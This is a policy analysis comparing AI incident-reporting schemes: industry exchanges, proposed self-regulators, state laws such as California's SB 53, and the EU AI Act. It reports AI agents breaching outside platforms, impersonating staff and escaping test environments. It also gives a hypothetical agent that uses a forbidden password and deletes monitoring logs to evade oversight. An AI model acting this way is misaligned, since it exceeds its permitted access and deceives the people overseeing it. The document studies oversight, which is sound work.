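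The "threats" category doesn't fit such an event, because it covers attacks on models, and here the models were the attackers. "Capabilities of concern" fits in part, since the Forum's examples include hacking and model autonomy. But besides knowing that a model can break into a company, another developer would want to know which barrier failed, what the agent was trying to do and how long it took anyone to notice.

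The "vulnerabilities" category might cover more of this, since a tendency to break out of a test could count as a weakness that compromises a model's safety. However, the Forum's examples in this category are all attempts by someone to trick or corrupt a model, and a hole in the test environment isn't a flaw in the model. A developer could probably find a category for the event if it wanted to share it, but could also reasonably argue that it was out of scope.

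Members don't have to share anything. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and says that it "enables" signatories to share. Its public descriptions of the agreement mention no event that a member must disclose and no deadline for disclosure.

This matters most for early warnings. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), researchers say warning signs appeared two months before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour should have triggered a faster response. If a developer shares such signs promptly, the others can look for the same behaviour in their own tests. The agreement arguably allows such sharing, but a developer that hasn't recognised the signs as serious is unlikely to volunteer them.

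Other events happen outside the six companies. In October 2026 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Neither organisation is a Forum member. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported that the agents had accessed no private data. Developers could learn from this near-miss because Epoch AI chose to publish it.

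### How the Forum compares with INPO

The Forum's exchange and INPO's both rely on companies trusting each other with unflattering information. INPO then does much more with it.

| Function | INPO | Frontier Model Forum, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting events | Plants send in events by set deadlines, the shortest of which is six business days | Members may share information in three categories; no deadline |
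| Screening | Staff screen and analyse each record | No procedure described |
| Graded reports | Four levels, according to importance and whether they recommend action | None described |
| Required action | Plants must act on the recommendations in the top two levels | None; members may use the information for the listed purposes |
| Peer checks | A major visit to each plant about every two years | None described |
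| Sanctions | Complaints to the chief executive and the board, then suspension; poor grades can also raise insurance costs | None described |

The Forum may do more in private than it has described, as INPO certainly does. Suppose one developer's agents escape a test through a flaw in software that several laboratories use. If the Forum worked like INPO, the developer would have about a week to file an initial report that the others could read. The Forum's staff would judge how widely the flaw applied and recommend a fix. Each laboratory would have to respond, and a visiting team would later check whether the response had worked. Under the actual agreement, the developer can choose whether to tell the others, and they can choose whether to check their own systems.

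Screening is probably the most important thing to add, because it takes an analyst like Dunn to show how serious a near-miss could have been. The Forum seems aware of the problem. It warned in its May 2026 paper that information can fail to reach the people who need it because nobody has been "clearly designated to receive or act on" it. The Forum's exchange is less than two years old, so it isn't far behind INPO, which had a screening programme within about three years of its founding.

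Peer checks would be much harder to copy. An AI researcher who visits a rival might see its training methods or an unreleased model, whereas a nuclear engineer at another company's plant sees familiar equipment and learns little that would win customers. The Forum could use permanent inspectors instead of borrowed ones, but it would lose some of the up-to-date expertise that makes INPO's visitors hard to fool.

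In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). It could reach companies that the Forum leaves out, but it may also divide reports between two exchanges. If the exchanges don't pass reports to each other, each might receive too few reports of a common fault for anyone to recognise it.

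### The FINRA model

In 2026 several people proposed an AI body with much more power than the Forum has. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms.

Thomas explains that firms must join such a self-regulator and pay for it. Its rules have the force of law, and a firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can add to, change or delete its rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

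Developers might be more guarded with a FINRA for AI than nuclear plants are with INPO, because a FINRA-style body could punish them for what they revealed, and INPO has no such legal powers.

#### Google's proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it, its board would combine independent directors with company representatives, and a federal agency would supervise it and hold a veto. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments as possible supervisors. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. A frontier model could initially be defined as one trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

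Google said leading laboratories need a common framework for incident reporting, among other things, but it didn't say which events they should report, how soon or to whom. The organisation would check that companies had incident response plans before they released frontier models, but having a plan doesn't oblige a company to tell anyone else about an incident.

Google's ideas about audits suggest how it might treat such information. Each year an outside auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. That seems a fair way to get problems fixed, but other developers would learn from them only if the final report still recorded what was wrong and the FARO passed on the lesson.

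The scope could also be too narrow. Google wants the first scientific benchmarks to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These benchmarks might miss an agent that evades its operator's controls without doing anything in those areas. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects more broadly that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

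#### Hassabis's proposal

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would have federal oversight, funding mostly from industry, and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US.

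Hassabis did not propose a duty to report incidents. His closest provision would have developers work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. The tests could check for deception and attempts to get around safety limits, so they might catch some dangerous behaviour. But the agents that Hiscott and colleagues described came from internal environments. A review that begins a month before release could miss an event during development, unless the developer had to disclose it.

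Thomas's own design comes closer to a channel for near-misses. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would sit on a cross-company committee and could alert the self-regulator's board directly to emerging risks. They could do this without waiting for their company to decide that an event was reportable, although they would still be its employees. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the power grid, has a similar committee.

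#### Who would supervise it

Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version of the idea that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The new body would report to the SEC. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to supervise self-regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

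Nguyen and colleagues are concerned that outside evaluators currently see only what a company chooses to show them, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. They want companies to commit to several years of funding and access together, including access to unreleased systems. They would also settle in advance which findings are public, which stay with the laboratory and which are classified. An incident channel would need similar rules, since a detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a company could be useful to the public, to other developers and to a hostile government.

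### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By mid-September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were developing their own standards body. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. OpenAI confirmed that the idea for the body came from Hassabis's proposal.

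On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead with the plan without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, certifying outside auditors and reporting safety incidents.

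| Proposal | Incident reporting | Government oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2026 | Named as an aim, without triggers, deadlines or a recipient; the body would verify response plans | A federal agency with a veto |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | No duty to report; joint work on critical vulnerabilities after release | Federal oversight, by an agency not named |
| Standards Authority, September 2026 | Would set standards for reporting; details not public | None |

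The Standards Authority is the only one of these that would set standards specifically for incident reports. It might collect the reports itself and warn other developers, as INPO does, or it might only tell companies what a good report to a government should contain. Stan notes that its enforcement powers are not yet known, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the standard.

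Without a federal supervisor, the authority would resemble INPO more than FINRA. But INPO's influence depends partly on its members' insurer and on the NRC, and no federal agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The government has intervened case by case, and Thomas says that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model until the two sides negotiated an end to the restrictions. Companies learn from such an intervention that the government can stop them, but not which incidents to report.

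The White House has since moved further towards self-regulation. On September 29 President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, but these promises have little legal force, as reflected in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord does at least include xAI, which is not in the Forum.

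Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have a standards body operating before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September, The Information reported early 2027 as a possible date. In early December the Standards Authority still appeared to be only a plan, and the three companies had apparently not announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules on which incidents members would have to report.

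## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

State law already requires AI developers to report some events, whatever the Standards Authority decides. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Before SB 53 took effect, a Stanford University group studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly carried out incident reports (CalMatters, 2025).

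AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

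### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must report any of these events:

- Weight theft or tampering: someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.)
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
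- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under several further conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

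Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it causes no actual harm. For example, if an AI agent acting alone broke into a hospital chain's computers and did $400 million of damage but injured nobody, the developer would have to report this only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

Theft is an even clearer gap. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt. If a buyer used the stolen weights to injure people a year later, the duty to report would presumably begin when the developer discovered the connection, far too late for other developers to check their own security. The $1 billion threshold doesn't help much either. Stolen weights might be worth that much, and the law counts intangible property, but the loss has to involve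 the model doing one of the three listed things, which don't include a person copying the weights.

Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident to satisfy the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, one of their changes limited some kinds of incident to events that actually cause harm.

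A similar rule for reactors would not have covered the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. It might not have covered Three Mile Island either, because nobody was injured and estimates of the cost range from below $1 billion to above it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it didn't already know. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. That seems right for theft in particular, because it is fairly easy to define and other developers could act on the warning immediately.

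### When a model deceives its developer

Only the deception part of the definition can cover a near-miss, but an event has to meet five conditions to qualify under it. Suppose a coding agent working inside the company that built it copies a password it was not supposed to use, then deletes the monitoring log entries that would have shown this. An engineer notices the gap, and nobody is harmed.

The agent must have used "deceptive techniques", and deleting the log entries probably qualifies. If it had copied the password openly and left the log intact, its behaviour might have been just as dangerous but would not have been deceptive.

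The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. An agent that hid its actions from a customer's monitoring system, but not from its developer, would not meet this condition.

The agent's purpose must have been to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which is harder to establish because the agent might have deleted the log entries while clearing disk space. The engineer would see the same gap in the log either way, and evidence about an AI system's reasons is often poor.

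The event must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A company that built a test to see whether the agent would tamper with logs would not have to report tampering during that test. The exception probably would not apply if the agent tampered with logs during a test of its programming skill, because that test was meant to elicit something else.

Finally, the agent must have acted in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The company could argue that the password opened nothing important and that the event came nowhere near killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. A critic could answer that a model that conceals its actions is more dangerous in every later task. Both positions are reasonable because the law doesn't specify what the increase should be measured against, and the company is the first to decide whether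 the event meets this condition.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an event was deceptive, or indicates more risk, until someone has investigated it. Reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. The NRC's triggers mostly avoid this problem because they depend on things plant staff can observe. An AI law could use similar triggers, such as an agent altering its own logs or reaching a network its operator had blocked it from.

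### Filing a report

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority might be the police rather than Cal OES. Developers and members of the public can both report incidents to Cal OES in confidence through an online portal, which the agency describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

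The reporting form has to cover only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A one-paragraph report could satisfy SB 53's reporting requirement, but it would give the state much less information than a nuclear plant's licensee event report, which has to cover causes and corrective action. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand more information.

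Evidence of an incident could also be lost. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that none of the California, New York and Illinois laws specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no such rule for incident logs, which may be the only record of what an agent did.

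### Who may see it

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption settles in advance whether such reports can be kept from the public, a question INPO and the NRC spent years litigating, and it gives AI developers more secrecy than nuclear plants get for their event reports.

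Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of recipients doesn't include other AI developers or companies that might be attacked in the same way. SB 53 therefore creates no equivalent of the NRC's notices to plants. Developers may still warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but the law doesn't require it.

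The secrecy also does little to protect a developer from enforcement. SB 53 has no safe harbour to stop the government from using a report against the company that filed it. Cal OES may share reports with state agencies, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law. A company's lawyers are likely to edit even a short and plain statement with enforcement in mind.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due that day, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports. With so few frontier developers, it may be difficult to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose it was, but even a count of incidents would be informative.

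### Penalties and the federal alternative

A large frontier developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision doesn't cover them.

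Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting rule, and failing to meet it violates California law.

This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could make otherwise voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that chose it. Cal OES could also lose the reports it is meant to collect, because the federal document need not require any report to California. Its annual summary would then cover fewer incidents, unless the federal government sent it copies.

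### Confidential summaries of internal risks

SB 53 has a separate channel for risks from models that developers use internally, which may be more capable and less restricted than those they sell. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must limit access to staff who specifically need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

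In a candid summary, a company could tell the state about near-misses that the incident rule leaves out, such as an agent that repeatedly tried to get around its monitoring. But the law doesn't specify what the summary must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a company having done a risk assessment, and the assessment has no minimum standard, the company has an incentive to do less assessment. SB 53 partly counters this incentive by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage internal risks, including models that circumvent oversight. They can be fined for not following the framework, although they write it themselves.

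Cal OES may also be unable to share the summaries, because the provision that lets officials pass on incident reports doesn't mention summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since information about unreleased models may matter most to federal national security officials.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

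Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share the concerns and their responses each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

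The main weakness is that these rules protect few people. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies, and the Assembly committee confirms that contractors lost their protection. An engineer who works on a shopping assistant and sees an agent deleting logs would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report a violation, but a developer that keeps quiet about a near-miss commits no violation if SB 53 never required a report.

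The whistleblower rules use a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which FindLaw reproduces. It includes theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property, and it also applies to less powerful models. The definition affects which employees qualify for protection but does not add to what a company must report. Legislators could have used the same wording in the reporting rules to cover many more thefts.

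### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's definition. They give developers much less time.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds, three of which require harm | Same four kinds | Same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
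| If there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

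The starting point of each deadline matters almost as much as its length. Suppose that on March 2, 2027, a developer's engineer finds the deleted log entries and good evidence that the agent was hiding something dangerous. The company's lawyers take until March 20 to conclude that this was a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the report is probably due on March 5. In California, it is due on March 17 if the company "discovered" the incident when the engineer did, but the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 20 and has until April 4.

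The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks the three laws amount to a national standard because developers will operate in all three states. Starting in 2027, that standard will effectively be to report incidents within 72 hours, since a developer that has already reported to New York and Illinois gains little by waiting another 12 days to report to California.

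New York's office can also write rules requiring more information, including information from after a critical safety incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such rules could fix the thin reports. The office may share both incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government agencies. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Legislators dropped whistleblower protections that were in an early version of the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, calls this a missed opportunity.

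The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check that regulators in California and New York can't rely on. A large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but doesn't directly cover whether the developer reported every incident it should have. An auditor who looked closely at the procedures might still find an unreported incident.

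### Proposed changes to SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after its agents breached Hugging Face. The law's disclosure rules did not cover the breach, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before external release. It defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from getting around the developer's controls.

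OpenAI's definition improves on SB 53 by requiring neither injury nor deception, and the word "could" might cover some near-misses. But it closely fits the kind of attack OpenAI had just been forced to explain, and it would leave out the theft of model weights and an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. Monitoring would help other companies only if the developer also had to report what it found.

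In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though the safeguards might still be needed. OpenAI made a similar point about small companies in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. The objection is stronger against the monitoring and security requirements, which OpenAI said had caused it great cost and delay, than against incident reports, which cost little to write. California could also limit the new duties to large frontier developers.

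OpenAI made its request near the end of the legislative session. In September, Newsom signed an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Their recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would need legislation. They include expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout a model's development, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

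SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't require this for the definition of a critical safety incident, where updates would matter most for incident reporting.

Cal OES has to decide how to handle the reports it gets. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, says the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. The guide advises California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says that how the state triages that information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Chen has since joined Cal OES.

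The NRC's Clearinghouse does this sorting for nuclear events. Cal OES may have few reports to sort under the present definition. If California widens the definition, the volume looks manageable for now. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A few specialists could read that many reports closely, provided the reports contained more than a date and a short statement.

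## The EU AI Act's serious-incident duties

If someone steals a copy of a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured as a result, the developer would probably have to report the theft to the European Union within five days, but would not have to report it to California. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains two separate duties to report a "serious incident", which people often confuse.

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment. OpenAI is subject to Article 55(1)(c) for its largest models, while a software firm that builds a tool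 for screening job applicants on one of those models would be subject to Article 73.

| | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Main recipient | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
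| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Formally August 2026, but probably December 2027 or later in practice |

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

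- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is much broader than California's. One death is enough, and there is no $1 billion threshold. But it covers only harm that has already happened, so a similar rule for reactors would have covered Three Mile Island but not the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse.

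The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act doesn't require companies to report an ordinary "incident". A company must report if its system probably caused the harm, even before it has proof. It must also report a serious infrastructure disruption within two days if it can't yet tell whether the damage is irreversible. These rules cover doubt about the cause or permanence of harm, but they don't extend the duty to harm that somebody prevented.

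The fundamental-rights category comes closest to covering events that injure nobody. An AI agent that copied thousands of people's medical records might qualify, even if nobody lost money or fell ill. The Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the draft guidance would limit the category to significant, large-scale interference with those rights.

The draft is less helpful on property damage, which it treats as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, though the damage should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. This test works for a crushed machine but not very well for a deleted database. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's vague terms.

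It can be hard to tell whether an event counts as a serious incident under the Act. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an AI compliance trainer could not clearly fit this event into the Act's definition. Nobody had died, infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights law. Despite that article's title, OpenAI did not report the wiki takeover, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). It did report the breach of Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think that breach was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

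The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for essential services and other important organisations, has a wider reporting trigger than the AI Act. Under NIS2, an incident is reportable if it "is capable of causing" severe operational disruption, and the AI Act has no equivalent wording.

### What model developers report

Commitment 9 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines in days and lists what an incident report should contain, details that Article 55 leaves out. Following the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

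The deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the loss of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

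Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer can't wait for an investigation to finish. The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is half as long as the deadline for a death, which makes sense because the attack may still be under way and other targets may have time to protect themselves.

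If an AI agent attacked a hospital chain's computers and caused $400 million in damage, the Code would require a report within five days, even though California's law might not require one.

The first report must cover:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and the material that documents its part
- the developer's response, and anything it recommends that the authorities do.

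The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It also adds any related patterns from the developer's monitoring. The final report is much closer to a nuclear plant's licensee event report than to the "short and plain statement" that California accepts.

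An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The developer therefore has a good deal of control over when the 60 days begin. The four-weekly updates limit the damage from delay by keeping the AI Office informed.

Samwald and colleagues also addressed the loss of evidence, which none of the American state laws do. They reasoned that the information leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer notices the incident. Signatories therefore commit to tracking relevant information in advance and keeping their documentation for at least five years. Signatories also commit to looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to telling users and other companies how to report them.

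On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal suggests adding a field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

### Stolen weights and near-misses

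The Code explicitly covers the theft of weights. Its glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to a model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opened the files without copying them would seem to meet this definition, as would a model that copied itself to an outside server.

A theft of model weights is probably reportable even if it causes no further harm. The Code names such theft and sets a deadline for reporting it, which would be pointless if the developer had to wait until somebody used the weights to cause harm. The Commission's draft guidance also notes that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and it refers model providers to Commitment 9. A developer could still argue that the theft alone isn't reportable, because Commitment 9 is about "serious incidents", the Act's definition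 of that term in Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own.

Near-misses get less. The Code defines a near-miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and gives it no reporting deadline. Developers must still take near-misses into account in several ways:

- They consider them when identifying a model's systemic risks.
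- They reassess their safety framework if near-misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.
- They update the Model Report, in which they describe a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, if near-misses give them reason to.
- They include data on near-misses in a serious incident report if the two appear to be connected.

The AI Office could therefore learn of a near-miss late and indirectly. If a near-miss led a developer to change its safety framework, the developer would have to give the AI Office the new version, with a log explaining the change, within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would also get any updated Model Report. But a blocked attempt to delete a company's code might never appear in either document. The developer decides whether the event is relevant to systemic risk, and there may be nobody in Bert Dunn's position to ask what would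 have happened if the permission check had failed.

### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

Article 73 of the Act sets the reporting deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may submit an incomplete report to meet the deadline.

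The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The draft guidance lists changes to log files among the alterations to consider.

Companies that use a high-risk system and identify a serious incident must also immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

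Article 73 covers fewer critical infrastructure incidents than its two-day deadline suggests. Other EU laws already require operators of power, water and transport systems to report disruptions, so the draft limits AI Act reports about high-risk systems in those sectors to breaches of fundamental rights. Operators would report a power cut caused by such a system to the authorities responsible for those other laws. This avoids duplicate reports, but officials who study AI failures may have to get the details from another agency.

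The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. That September it published a draft and a separate reporting form for high-risk systems in *AI Act* (2025), and it took comments until November 7. The draft had blanks where examples should have gone. The Commission was still offering only the draft in May 2026, and it does not appear to have published a final version since.

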